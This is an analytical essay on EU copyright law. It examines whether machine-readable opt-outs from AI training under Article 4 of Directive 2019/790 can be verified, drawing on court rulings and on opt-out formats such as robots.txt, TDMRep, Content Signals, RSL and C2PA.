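# Machine-readable opt-outs from AI training under Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive: can they serve as checkable consent?

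## What Article 4 permits and what a reservation of rights is

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) lets anyone copy works they have lawful access to in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rightholder (the owner of the copyright or a related right) has expressly reserved that use. For works on the open web, the reservation should be machine-readable, so that software can find and process it.

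The legal scholars Margoni and Kretschmer record that the rule entered the draft quite late, after a proposal by the Dutch delegation, and that the provisions on mining drew far less attention than other parts of the Directive. Companies then began to train large AI models on text and images from the web. It now matters a great deal whether a refusal posted on a website affects that training, and whether anyone outside the companies can tell. Such a fact is checkable if an outsider can confirm it from evidence, without relying on the word of the party being examined.

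### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a freelance writer keeps the copyright in an article about local hiking trails but lets a hotel publish it on the hotel's website. The hotel rents the site from a hosting company. Of the three, only the writer is the article's rightholder.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, visits the site. It requests a page from its list of addresses, saves what the server returns, and adds any new links to the list. It usually sends a name, called the user agent, with its requests, but the name may be false. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives its crawler's name as CCBot, and the organisation warns elsewhere on its site that other crawlers falsely use that name. Common Crawl therefore runs CCBot from dedicated network addresses, which a site's operator can look up to check whether a visit was genuine.

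A crawler that follows the usual convention requests robots.txt before it fetches pages. This text file, at the root of the website, lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. Two lines disallow CCBot across a whole site: "User-agent: CCBot" and, under it, "Disallow: /". The file is only a request, so the server still delivers pages to a crawler that ignores it, unless the operator blocks the crawler by other means. Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025), in *A Thousand Times No*, the transcript of a conference panel on opt-outs, describe compliance as "strictly voluntary".

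If nothing stops CCBot, Common Crawl may store the hotel's page in its public archive of crawled web pages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes this archive as the main source of web data for training AI models. No person looks at the individual pages because there are too many. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. The archive is a sample and rarely holds a full site, so the hiking article may be in one crawl and missing from the next. Common Crawl stores the robots.txt files separately, alongside the pages.

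A team building a training dataset starts with one or more such archives or the output of its own crawler. It extracts the plain text from each page and throws away menus and advertisements. It sorts the text by language, removes duplicates and discards text that its filters rate as spam or poor writing. Some teams also drop every page from addresses on a blocklist. A few paragraphs about hiking trails remain from the hotel's page, with the web address attached if the team chose to keep it.

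In training, software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token. The finished model consists of those parameters and contains no list of the pages used to train it.

The crawler encounters the opt-out signal, the technical expression of a reservation, only when it visits the site. It can read the signal in robots.txt before requesting the page, or in the headers and tags that arrive with the page. The text is then passed on without the robots.txt file. A dataset team can still check archived robots.txt files or visit the live site again, but it has to decide to do so. Suppose the hotel adds the two lines to its robots.txt in September. Common Crawl rechecks these files periodically, so CCBot will eventually stop visiting, but the lines don't affect the copy in the August archive or the copies that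 dataset teams have already downloaded. If a travel forum has reposted the article, a crawler visiting the forum reads the forum's robots.txt, not the hotel's.

### The four paragraphs of Article 4

Copyright matters for text and data mining because nearly every step makes a copy, and EU law gives rightholders the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying. According to the Directive's recitals (the numbered explanations that precede its articles), some mining needs no permission, either because it uses mere facts and data, which are free to use, or because it involves no copying in the legal sense. All other mining requires either the rightholder's permission or an exception in the law.

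Article 4 creates an exception for text and data mining (the "TDM exception"). Article 4(1) requires member states to allow "reproductions and extractions of lawfully accessible works" for this purpose. The Directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The exception applies to copyright in texts and pictures, and also to databases, computer programs and the special right of press publishers in their publications. Anyone may rely on it, including for commercial purposes. It covers only copying and extraction, so a company that relies on it gains no right to publish what it has copied.

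Article 4 permits mining only if the miner has lawful access to the work. Under Recital 18, this includes access to works made available to the public online, such as the hotel's page. A subscriber who can read an article behind a paywall also has lawful access, but someone who bypasses the paywall does not.

Whether training an AI model counts as text and data mining (TDM) is disputed because, as Rendle and colleagues remark, legislators in 2019 probably did not have generative AI in mind. The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to rule. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar addressed the question on 3 November 2026 in his opinion on *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the Court, in which a Hungarian operator of web portals sued over the Gemini chatbot. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*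 (2026), he considers that the TDM exception generally permits the use of protected works to train a large language model. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, adds that this applies unless publishers opt out. The opinion does not bind the judges. Szpunar (2026) also cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on questions the case does not strictly raise, including training, are provisional.

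The second paragraph of Article 4 lets miners keep their copies "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". It sets no fixed time limit and does not require miners to report deletions. A company that trains a new model every year from the same stored pages could argue that it still needs them, and an outsider would have trouble showing otherwise.

Under Article 4(3), the exception applies only if the use has not been "expressly reserved by their rightholders in an appropriate manner", and the paragraph gives machine-readable means as an example for online content. Recital 18 is stricter, because it recognises only machine-readable means as appropriate for content that is publicly available online. These include "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Much of the wording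 of Article 4(3) is open to argument, including what counts as "expressly", who is a rightholder and what a machine can read, and courts have begun to disagree about it.

Once a valid reservation exists, the exception no longer applies to that work, and the miner needs permission. Under the paragraph, rightholders do not have to give a reason, pay a fee or register. A reservation does not affect uses other than mining. The recital adds that rightholders should be able to take measures to ensure that others respect their reservations, but it does not specify which measures.

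Article 4(3) does not specify when a reservation must be in place to cover a copy. The crawler copied the hiking article in August, the hotel posted its refusal in September, and a dataset team may make a new copy by downloading the archive in December. The provision leaves open whether the team must honour the September refusal or may rely on the site as it stood in August.

A reservation is a legal act by the rightholder. It is usually expressed through an opt-out signal, a line in a file or a tag in a page, so the two are easy to confuse. But anyone with access to the server can add the signal, which in the example means the hotel or its hosting company. Lawenda points out that most website operators do not write their own robots.txt, and that shop platforms, hosting providers and similar services often write such lines for thousands of sites at once. The hiking article can therefore carry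 a signal its writer has never heard of. The writer may also refuse AI training in plain terms on a personal website without that refusal appearing on the hotel's page.

Since 2024 the reservation has had a second legal basis in the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect reservations made under Article 4(3).

### Research under Article 3

Under its fourth paragraph, Article 4 does not affect Article 3, a separate exception that lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 3 has no reservation clause, so a university group may copy the hotel's page for a study of tourism even if the writer has reserved their rights.

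Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict the research exception in Article 3 unenforceable, but it does not do the same for Article 4. A publisher can therefore forbid commercial mining in a subscription contract, but not research mining. *Articles 3-4*, a guide by White and Bogataj Jančič that presents the views of library and open-access advocates, counts Article 3's protection against contract terms and technical locks as part of the main difference between the two exceptions. Article 3 also lets researchers keep their copies to verify results if they store them securely. Rightholders may protect the security of their servers, but only as far as necessary.

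The Directive restricts who can claim this privilege. A research organisation must either work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. Research organisations may still partner with businesses and use a private partner's technical tools.

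This makes compliance harder to check from outside. Suppose an investigator finds the hiking article in a public dataset, and the writer had validly reserved the rights to it. A company that compiled the dataset for a commercial model would have needed permission, while a university that compiled it for research would not. The investigator can't tell from the file alone whether the copying was lawful, and has to establish who made the copy and why. If a company later downloads the university's dataset, it makes its own copy, and on the wording of Article 3 it cannot rely on the research exception for that copy.

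### Refusal, silence and permission

Copyright is ordinarily opt-in, but Article 4 makes mining opt-out. Rendle and colleagues illustrate the difference with Spotify, which has to obtain a licence before it offers a song, and YouTube, where material can stay up unless the rightholder objects.

Consent is a permission that the rightholder gives, while a reservation is a refusal. Most works on the web have neither, and when a company mines one of them, its permission comes from the legislature. The owner may be content with that, may never have heard of Article 4, or may have no access to the server that hosts the work. A reservation also doesn't have to be final. The recitals state that rightholders should remain able to license uses outside the research exception, and a publisher may reserve its rights just to be asked and paid.

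Kaufman (2024), in *Protecting Commercial AI Rights is Harder than You Think*, explains how the legislators came to treat silence as permission. Kaufman, an executive at a company that sells copyright licences and so has a stake in the matter, understood from conversations with EU officials that the legislators had two kinds of content in mind. The first was material from professional publishers, who control their own sites and can be expected to reserve their rights if they want to. The second was comments on Reddit or Facebook, whose writers were unlikely to care. A great deal of writing fits neither description. Kaufman lists pirated copies, technical standards that someone has lawfully posted against the owner's wishes, and early versions of papers on preprint servers whose copyright later passed to a journal. Pirate sites will carry no reservation, and Kaufman thinks it highly unlikely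 that a European court would read that as a waiver. Kaufman considers a waiver "Doubtful, but murky" in the case of the standards.

Whether a reservation can do the work of checkable consent therefore comes down to four questions, and they need different evidence.

1. Is there a reservation, and who made it? Anyone can fetch a robots.txt file and see what is in it. The file seldom identifies who decided on its contents, or whether that person had any rights in the works on the site.
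2. Did the collector read it? A server's log can show that a crawler requested robots.txt and which pages it fetched afterwards. The log belongs to whoever runs the server, which in the example is not the writer.
3. Was the work kept out of training? Even a crawler that obeys every signal leaves this open, because the same text may have come in from the travel forum or from an older archive. In *Like Company v Google* the Advocate General advised the court to set the training questions aside, partly because there was no evidence that the publisher's articles had been used to train Gemini's models. That is a finding about proof. The articles may or may not have been in the data.
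4. Does the signal, or its absence, express the rightholder's choice? The hotel's robots.txt cannot settle this. The answer depends on what the writer knew and wanted, and on whether the writer had any means of putting a signal on the page.

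## What courts and national laws accept as a valid reservation

Article 4(3) and Recital 18 do not fit together well. The article gives machine-readable means only as an example of how to reserve rights, while the recital requires them for content publicly available online. The recital also counts website terms as machine-readable means, although lawyers write those terms for people to read.

Suppose the hotel's terms of use say "Nobody may use the content of this site to train AI." If "machine-readable" only means that software can download the sentence, practically all text on the web qualifies and the requirement excludes very little, perhaps a notice in a scanned image. If it means that software must be able to recognise the sentence as a refusal and skip the site without human help, few website terms would have qualified when the legislators adopted the Directive in 2019, and it is hard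 to see why they mentioned terms at all. A recital guides the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so courts have had some freedom in interpreting the requirement and have used it.

### National wordings

A directive binds the member states, so a rightholder who sues a company relies on the national law that implements it. The wording of these laws varies. Under Section 44b(3) of the German Copyright Act, a reservation for works accessible online is effective only if it is machine-readable. The Polish act requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, so on a literal reading, a sentence in the terms of use would probably not be enough by itself. The Czech and Hungarian provisions follow the Directive's wording more closely, and the Slovak one doesn't prescribe a form.

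The hotel's sentence could therefore be valid in Slovakia but not in Germany. National courts must interpret their own law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording permits, which may reduce the difference. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle what the Directive requires.

Copyright is also territorial, and the law of the country where an unlawful copy was made usually applies. The writer does not know where a crawler's operator stored the page or where a dataset team downloaded the archive. Some of this copying happens outside the EU, and Szpunar devotes a section of his opinion to whether EU law can protect works against training there. An investigator may therefore read a reservation in full and still not know which country's test it has to pass.

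### Three rulings on scraping and indexing

Some courts have applied Article 4 in disputes about scraping, the automated copying of website content, rather than AI training. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, which the Amsterdam District Court decided on 30 October 2024, publishers objected to a news-aggregation service that automatically reused their RSS feeds, the files that list a site's latest articles for other software to fetch. Gauci's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* reports that the court treated Recital 18 as a binding instruction. A reservation for content on the open web had to be machine-readable, for example as metadata or tags, and without such a reservation the miner could still rely on the exception.

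That alone does not rule out website terms, since the recital lists them too. More importantly, the Amsterdam judges required that automated systems be able to detect and process the reservation in practice, though they did not insist on any one technical standard, according to *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the digital-policy organisation Open Future. Automated systems have trouble processing a reservation written in ordinary prose.

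The Danish Maritime and Commercial Court took nearly the opposite view in October 2025, in *BoligPortal v ReData*. The reservation was a ban on scraping or data mining in a privacy or data policy that anyone could open as an ordinary web page, and the court held that this could be appropriate. According to Open Future, the judges in effect equated being publicly accessible online with being machine-readable. An outsider can easily confirm that such a ban exists, but a company that wants to comply has to look for refusals in every document on a site, including those about other subjects.

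In a 2024 ruling on the scope of the exception, the Budapest Court of Appeal treated large-scale scraping and indexing of websites as text and data mining, Gauci notes. Search engines work by indexing, so on that reading a site that reserves its rights against all text and data mining has, on the face of it, also refused to appear in search results, which few site owners would want. A reservation meant to stop AI training may therefore need more specific wording than "text and data mining", the term the law uses.

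### Kneschke v LAION

The most detailed reasoning on reservations comes from a Hamburg case. LAION, a non-profit association for AI research, published a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-description pairs from the public web, which developers can use to train image generators. Before including a pair, LAION downloaded the image and used a trained model to compare it with the description. One image, by the photographer Robert Kneschke, came from the website of a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automatic downloading and scraping, according to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

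Kneschke sued over the copy that LAION made for this comparison. The case is therefore about preparing a dataset, one step before training.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It found that LAION was a research organisation and that the copying fell under the exception for scientific research, which does not let rightsholders opt out. Although this was enough to decide the case, the judges added that Article 4 would probably not have helped LAION, because the agency's terms contained a reservation.

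This remark did not decide anything, and accounts of it differ. Gauci takes it to mean that a reservation needs no particular technical form and that a clear statement for human readers could be enough. According to Open Future, the judges thought the terms could count as machine-readable because large language models can now process unstructured text. Open Future's account is more plausible because the German statute expressly requires machine-readable form, and a German court could not simply waive that requirement.

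Kneschke appealed, and on 10 December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court also ruled against him. This time the judges relied on both exceptions, so they had to examine the agency's terms properly. The reservation could fail on three points.

One objection was that the agency, not Kneschke, had written the reservation. According to the Regional Court's judgment, which Dalloz Actualité (2024) hosts in German, Kneschke answered that the agency's declaration should count as his own because the agency was marketing the photo for him. The appeal court later examined the agency's terms as a reservation covering his photo, and it did not reject them on the ground that they came from the agency.

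This helps people who sell through an agency, but Kneschke's argument depends on the agency acting for the photographer when it markets a photo. A hotel that publishes a writer's article acts for itself, and its hosting company has probably never heard of the writer. If the hosting company adds a refusal to the hotel's robots.txt, Kneschke's argument gives no reason to treat that refusal as the writer's.

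Another possible defect was that the terms never mentioned text and data mining. They told visitors not to "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose, and gave downloading, indexing, scraping and caching as examples. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the appeal court accepted that this general ban covered LAION's automated download. Under German law, a reservation can therefore be implied in a broader prohibition without using the statutory term, at least when a human judge interprets it.

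The reservation failed on the remaining point, its form. In the court's view, software must be able to interpret the text as well as capture it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. Open Future calls this "machine-actionable". The judges drew the requirement largely from the German government's explanatory memorandum to the implementing law. According to the memorandum, rightholders should be able to prohibit mining, but mining is typically an automated process and should be able to run automatically on online content. That would be impossible if a person had to read each site's terms first. The Directive's recitals contain no equivalent explanation, though Open Future considers the German reading fully in line with the purpose of the rule.

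The broad wording that had helped Kneschke on the second point counted against him here. The terms did not mention mining, so someone had to interpret them to see whether they excluded it. The judges observed that a machine would have to understand the text to do this.

They then asked whether software could have done this in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy. The date matters because, under this test, a reservation counts only if an automated process can obey it, so its validity depends on what automated processes can do at the time. Language models like those of 2025 were not yet widely available in 2021, and the court held that the agency's terms were not machine-readable then. Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about an identical dispute from 2025.

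An unchanged sentence on a web page can thus be void one year and valid another, which makes it hard for an outsider to establish whether a plain-language refusal was legally effective. A robots.txt file or a terms page shows what the site's operator wrote, and web archives may show when. An investigator would also need the date on which the company made its copy, which only the company may know, and evidence of what software could do on that date.

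heise online's *AI Training* reports that the appeal court allowed a further appeal. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case (I ZR 281/25) on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026), and judgment should follow on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The judgment may not settle what "machine-readable" means. Since LAION won on two independent grounds, the court could uphold its win under the research exception alone. It could also refer the interpretation of Article 4(3) to the CJEU.

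### Collecting societies and memorised lyrics

Kneschke had to argue that someone else's declaration counted as his. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, was more careful to establish who was reserving rights on whose behalf. It sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over song lyrics in OpenAI's models (*GEMA v OpenAI*), and LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) describes the steps it had taken. In May 2022 GEMA's general meeting amended the contract that songwriters and publishers sign with the society so that they would grant it the power to declare reservations under section 44b. GEMA's 2023 tariff for online music then required licensees to declare a reservation too, and GEMA also declared one on its own website.

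Each step is recorded in a document, whether an amended contract, a tariff or a notice. Anyone checking that a refusal comes from the rightholders can trace these documents from the songwriter to a licensee's website, which is rarely possible for a line in a robots.txt file. The system is weak where a website shows the lyrics without a licence, because GEMA's tariff does not bind its operator.

In a later Munich case brought by a music collecting society, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026) records that the society had declared a reservation for its whole repertoire in its website's imprint, the page on which German site operators identify themselves. A crawler can copy a song text from a fan page without opening that imprint. Even if it did open the imprint, it would need a list of the repertoire and a way to match the text against it to tell whether the reservation applied.

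In *GEMA v OpenAI*, ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple prompts, and the Munich court concluded that the model had memorised them. The court regarded the memorised lyrics as copies in their own right. It held that the TDM exception did not cover them because the exception permits copying for analysis, and storing text that the model can reproduce goes beyond that. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* summarises the outcome more cautiously, saying that training on protected works and reproducing them in outputs can infringe copyright.

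If other courts adopt this view, the exception will not apply to memorised works, and developers will need a licence for them whether or not the rightholder has made a reservation. Rightholders would also find it easier to prove their case, since anyone can look at a model's output. But the argument applies only to works that a model can reproduce. For the hiking article, which may have left no recognisable trace, the reservation remains the writer's only means of refusal.

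### The Advocate General's opinion

*Like Company v Google* could have produced an authoritative answer for the whole EU, but the dispute was poorly suited to that. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, offers free articles about Lake Balaton and earns its money from advertising. It does not claim copyright in the articles and relies only on the special right of press publishers over the online use of their publications. Its main example was a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Rijo recounts that a user asked Gemini for a summary, which included dimensions for a special pool, 25 metres by 15, that appeared nowhere in the article.

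Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers a question (retrieval-augmented generation), so even an accurate answer about the article is weak evidence that the article was in the training data. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical partly for lack of evidence that it was. The CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), the press release on his opinion, gives as a second reason that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the right Like Company relies on does not cover it.

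Szpunar addresses training anyway, for completeness. He finds that training a large language model involves copies of protected works and that the TDM exception generally permits them. He also applies the three-step test, under which a copyright exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. He concludes that the test gives no reason to read Article 4 more narrowly.

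Szpunar's view depends on two conditions, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The developer must have lawful access, which rules out manifestly illegal sources such as pirate sites and any circumvention of technical protection, and the rightholder must not have opted out. Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to opt out and expressly includes Google-Extended, a name that site operators can list in robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses by Google. He thinks even a reservation in the terms of use can suffice if current crawlers reliably interpret it. He regards uniform standards as ideal and thinks they are emerging.

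This comes close to the Hamburg appeal court's approach. Both depend on what software can do with the text, and neither accepts or rejects website terms as such. Szpunar's version leaves open which crawlers set the standard. If the standard is the crawler that made the copy, a company could benefit from using a crude one that cannot interpret the terms, and outsiders could not test it. If the standard is the best available technology, a claimant could at least run a public language model on the terms and show the court the result. The second reading therefore seems preferable, although a demonstration with today's model proves little about a copy made two years ago.

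Cornelißen reports that Szpunar points to the summary of training data, which the AI Act requires from providers of large models, as a way for rightholders to find out whether developers respect their reservations. Cornelißen mentions no other way.

Google had also argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license them for reuse in chatbot answers. Szpunar rejects this, according to Rijo. A publisher's silence is thus not consent to a chatbot retrieving and retelling an article, though it still leaves the exception for training in place. Szpunar would not treat every retrieval as an infringement, however. That depends on whether the chatbot got around a technical barrier such as a paywall, or whether its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original.

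Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's economic reasoning. By Schrepel's count, it rests on 34 premises about the market, 18 of them unsourced. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with the chatbot's provider, which no competition authority has found. The objection also matters for opt-outs, because a publisher that reserves its rights in the hope of being paid gains little if the provider can do without its content.

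The CJEU judges in *Like Company* are deliberating and have not announced a date for the judgment, which may not address the form of a reservation. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers, and none in the CJEU's summary is about what makes a reservation valid. If the Court follows its adviser and declares the training questions inadmissible, the judgment will not resolve the disagreement between Amsterdam, Copenhagen and Hamburg.

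### Do language models make website terms machine-readable?

The Hamburg Regional Court argued in passing that it would be odd if companies that train language models and sell them as tools for reading contracts could say that their software cannot understand a sentence like the hotel's. Gauci warns that if only technical signals count, power passes to the large publishers and platforms that can encode them, and smaller rightholders lose any practical means of refusing. But Gauci also thinks that a rule under which plain language is always enough would burden developers with an unworkable task.

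The objection that reading every website's terms would cost too much was a good one in 2021 but has become weak. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl covered 40.2 million hosts. Assume that each has one page of terms with 5,000 tokens, and that a small language model costs 10 cents per million tokens. Reading them all would take about 200 billion tokens and cost around $20,000. Finding the right pages and rereading them when they change could multiply that figure many times over, but a company that trains large models could still afford it.

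Errors are more of a problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of hosts refuse mining in their terms and that the model misclassifies 1% of hosts. It would miss about 8,000 of roughly 800,000 refusals. It would also wrongly flag some 394,000 hosts that had not refused, about a third of all those flagged. A cautious developer could drop every flagged host, though this would needlessly exclude about 1% of all hosts. The rightholders on the 8,000 missed hosts would have no similar remedy, and most would never learn of the error.

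LAION told the appeal court that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can locate, understand and correctly classify it without any risk of misinterpretation. Open Future, which reports the submission, agrees at least that automated systems need a shared vocabulary. Its analyst, Paul Keller, has a stake in this because he is an editor of a draft vocabulary for such signals. Requiring zero risk is too strict, since even the appeal judges had to interpret the agency's terms before they could say that these covered mining. But the agency's wording also shows why a vocabulary would help. Read literally, its ban on indexing excludes search engines, yet a business that sells photos online presumably wants customers to find them. A model that follows the text and one that infers the agency's intention would give different answers, and neither would be obviously wrong.

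González Otero argues in *AI and copyright* that nobody can verify compliance if it depends on a language model's probabilistic interpretation. Suppose the hotel complains that a company ignored its terms, and the company replies that its model found no reservation in them. The hotel can run another model that does find one, but this shows only that the two models disagree. To establish what happened, an outsider would need the company's model, its instructions and the version of the terms it was given. If the reservation is instead the two lines in robots.txt, anyone who has the file and the crawler's name can tell whether it applies. Robots.txt will keep this advantage even if language models improve, unless developers publish the classifier they use and keep its results.

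The counterargument is the burden on the rightholder. Someone who runs their own server can add two lines in a few minutes. Knowing which lines to add is harder, because at the end of 2025 Open Future named six formats besides plain robots.txt, and the European Commission was still consulting on a list of protocols that developers would have to honour. A short official list would considerably reduce this burden and weaken the case for relying on opt-outs written in prose.

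Accepting plain-language terms would not help people who control no website. González Otero mentions creators whose work circulates as files, by email or through file-sharing services, where robots.txt is irrelevant. Nor would it help the hiking writer, because the hotel sets the terms on its own site. The rightholders who gain are those who run a site and have written a refusal in ordinary words, but have never heard of the technical formats. For copies that companies make now, the reasoning of both the Hamburg appeal court and Szpunar gives these rightholders a fair argument that their refusal is valid. They will find it much harder to prove that a company's software should have detected the refusal on the day it made the copy.

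## How opt-out signals are written and what can be checked in each

Rightholders can use a technical format if they do not want their opt-out to depend on how a court or a language model interprets their prose. These formats attach the refusal either to a web address or to the work itself.

A location-based signal covers whatever a crawler finds at an address. The hotel's robots.txt applies to the hiking article, the hotel's own photos and its guests' reviews, no matter who owns them. A work-based signal sits in the file itself or in a registry entry that identifies the work, so it can in principle still apply when a photo is copied to another site. Under Article 4(3), rightholders reserve the use of works, not web pages, so a location-based signal only approximates what the law describes.

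### Signals attached to a web address

The format of robots.txt dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. The rules come in groups, each headed by a crawler's name. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site operators, gives an example that refuses the crawler OpenAI uses for training and admits the one it uses for ChatGPT's search:

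```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

A crawler that the file does not name may fetch everything, unless the file has a group for "*", which covers all other crawlers. If two rules in a group conflict, the one with the longer matching path applies. A crawler may fetch the whole site if the file is missing, but must stay away if its request for the file returns a server error. Crawlers normally reuse a stored copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so a visit a few hours after the hotel adds its lines may not be a breach.

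RFC 9309 has no terms for the purposes of crawling, so a reader has to infer from the name GPTBot that the site operator objects to AI training. Operators also have to learn every company's crawler names and keep up with new ones. If a company uses one crawler for both advertising and training, operators can't refuse only the training.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) was written for Article 4. Its developers, mostly from European publishing, work in a community group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which is not the same as a formal W3C standard. According to W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group*, a site can put the signal in an HTTP header (information that the server sends along with a page), in a file at a fixed address on the server, or in the page's own HTML. The header and the HTML version look like this:

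```
tdm-reservation: 1

<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The value 1 means the rights are reserved. A second field, tdm-policy, can link to a file with a contact address and licence terms. W3C's *Notes, September 30th, 2025* (2025) stress that the signal reserves the owner's rights over any mining but does not forbid it. A miner who finds the signal is expected to ask first.

TDMRep names no crawlers, so it also covers those its user has never heard of. But it has no category for AI training, because the group drafted it before generative AI became an issue. If other courts agree with the Budapest Court of Appeal that indexing is text and data mining, a TDMRep reservation covers search engines too.

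Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced Content Signals in September 2025 as an addition to robots.txt. Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray with a "Content Signals Policy"* suggests these lines for a site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

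A third category, ai-input, covers feeding a page to a model while it answers a question. Cloudflare defines the categories in comments that operators paste into the same file, so readers don't have to guess what an operator meant from a crawler's name. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that these comments also state that any restriction is an express reservation under Article 4.

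This precision makes a breach harder to detect. If a site disallows GPTBot and its log later shows a genuine GPTBot visit, the log is evidence that the crawler broke the rule. The Content Signals lines above allow every crawler to visit, and a visit could be for search or training. To detect a breach, an outsider would have to find out what the company did with the page afterwards.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which reached version 1.0 in November 2025, goes further and lets a site state its terms and prices. Its supporters are mainly US online publishers and the companies that deliver their pages. A line in robots.txt beginning "License:", or an HTTP header, gives the address of an XML file, which can contain entries such as these:

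```
<permits type="usage">search</permits>
<prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits>
```

Besides Cloudflare's three categories, RSL has `ai-index` for inclusion in an AI system's retrieval database, `ai-all` for every AI use, and `all` for any automated processing. Keller finds that RSL covers more concepts than any other vocabulary, but objects that it mixes up copyright with control over access. For example, the hotel could post a price for training on the hiking article, and a company that paid the hotel would still not have the writer's permission.

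### Signals attached to the work

Photographers and agencies have long embedded captions and credits in image files, using fields that the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, defines. An extension by the PLUS Coalition, a picture-licensing group, adds a field for data mining. In shortened form, a refusal of AI training looks like this:

```
plus:DataMining = DMI-PROHIBITED-AIMLTRAINING
```

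Other values refuse only generative AI training, or all mining except search indexing. The field stays with the file when someone copies it unchanged. But anyone with suitable software can edit the field, and web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress images, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*. The project is a blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies.

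The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed a more elaborate record, the manifest, which describes where a file came from and how people have changed it. Keller and Warso (2023), in *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training*, list its entries for data mining, AI training and generative AI training, each of which the signer can allow, prohibit or restrict. One entry reads:

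```
"c2pa.ai_training": {"use": "notAllowed"}
```

A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), now publishes these entries. The manifest has a digital signature, so software will detect a change from "notAllowed" to "allowed", but not the removal of the whole manifest, because the image then looks like one that never had a manifest.

TDM·AI avoids the problem of stripping by keeping the refusal outside the file. Software computes an International Standard Content Code (ISCC) from the content, and a registry stores the owner's preference under that code. Someone who finds a copy elsewhere can compute the code again and look it up. Resizing a photo changes nearly every byte of the file, but the part of the code that describes the photo's appearance stays the same or nearly the same. In *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), its answers to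 a European Commission questionnaire, Open Future called the approach conceptually strong but added that nobody had yet used TDM·AI in production and that it needed a working registry.

Spawning, a company founded by artists and engineers, ran an earlier registry that let creators search the LAION-5B dataset for their works and register a refusal. Keller and Warso report that Stability AI agreed to honour these requests, and that Spawning announced 80 million of them in March 2023. Spawning apparently ceased operating in the summer of 2025, and the registry is no longer publicly accessible, so a photographer who registered a refusal in 2023 can no longer point an investigator to the entry. A registry meant as evidence therefore has to outlast its first operator, or at least publish copies that others can keep.

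The European Commission reports in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it is finalising a study of a possible registry of its own, which would recognise works by digital fingerprints. The registry would complement other signals but could hardly replace them, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars states from making the protection of foreign works depend on formalities such as registration. The Commission says it wants to respect that obligation.

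Fingerprinting also produces false matches, and their number grows with the size of the collection. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches one in a billion pairs of unrelated images. In LAION's dataset of 5.85 billion images, each registered photo would have about six false matches. With 10 million registered photos, a developer who dropped every match would wrongly lose up to 1% of the dataset. That seems tolerable, but at one error in 10 million pairs, the method would be useless for a registry of that size.

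The table compares the formats by what an outsider can learn from the signal alone.

| Signal | Who set it? | When? | For which works? | For which uses? | Does it survive copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Someone with access to the server | No date in the file; web archives may help | Everything under a path | None stated, only fetching by named crawlers | No |
| TDMRep | Someone with access to the server; a policy file may name a contact | No date in the signal; web archives may help | A page or everything under a path | All text and data mining | Usually not |
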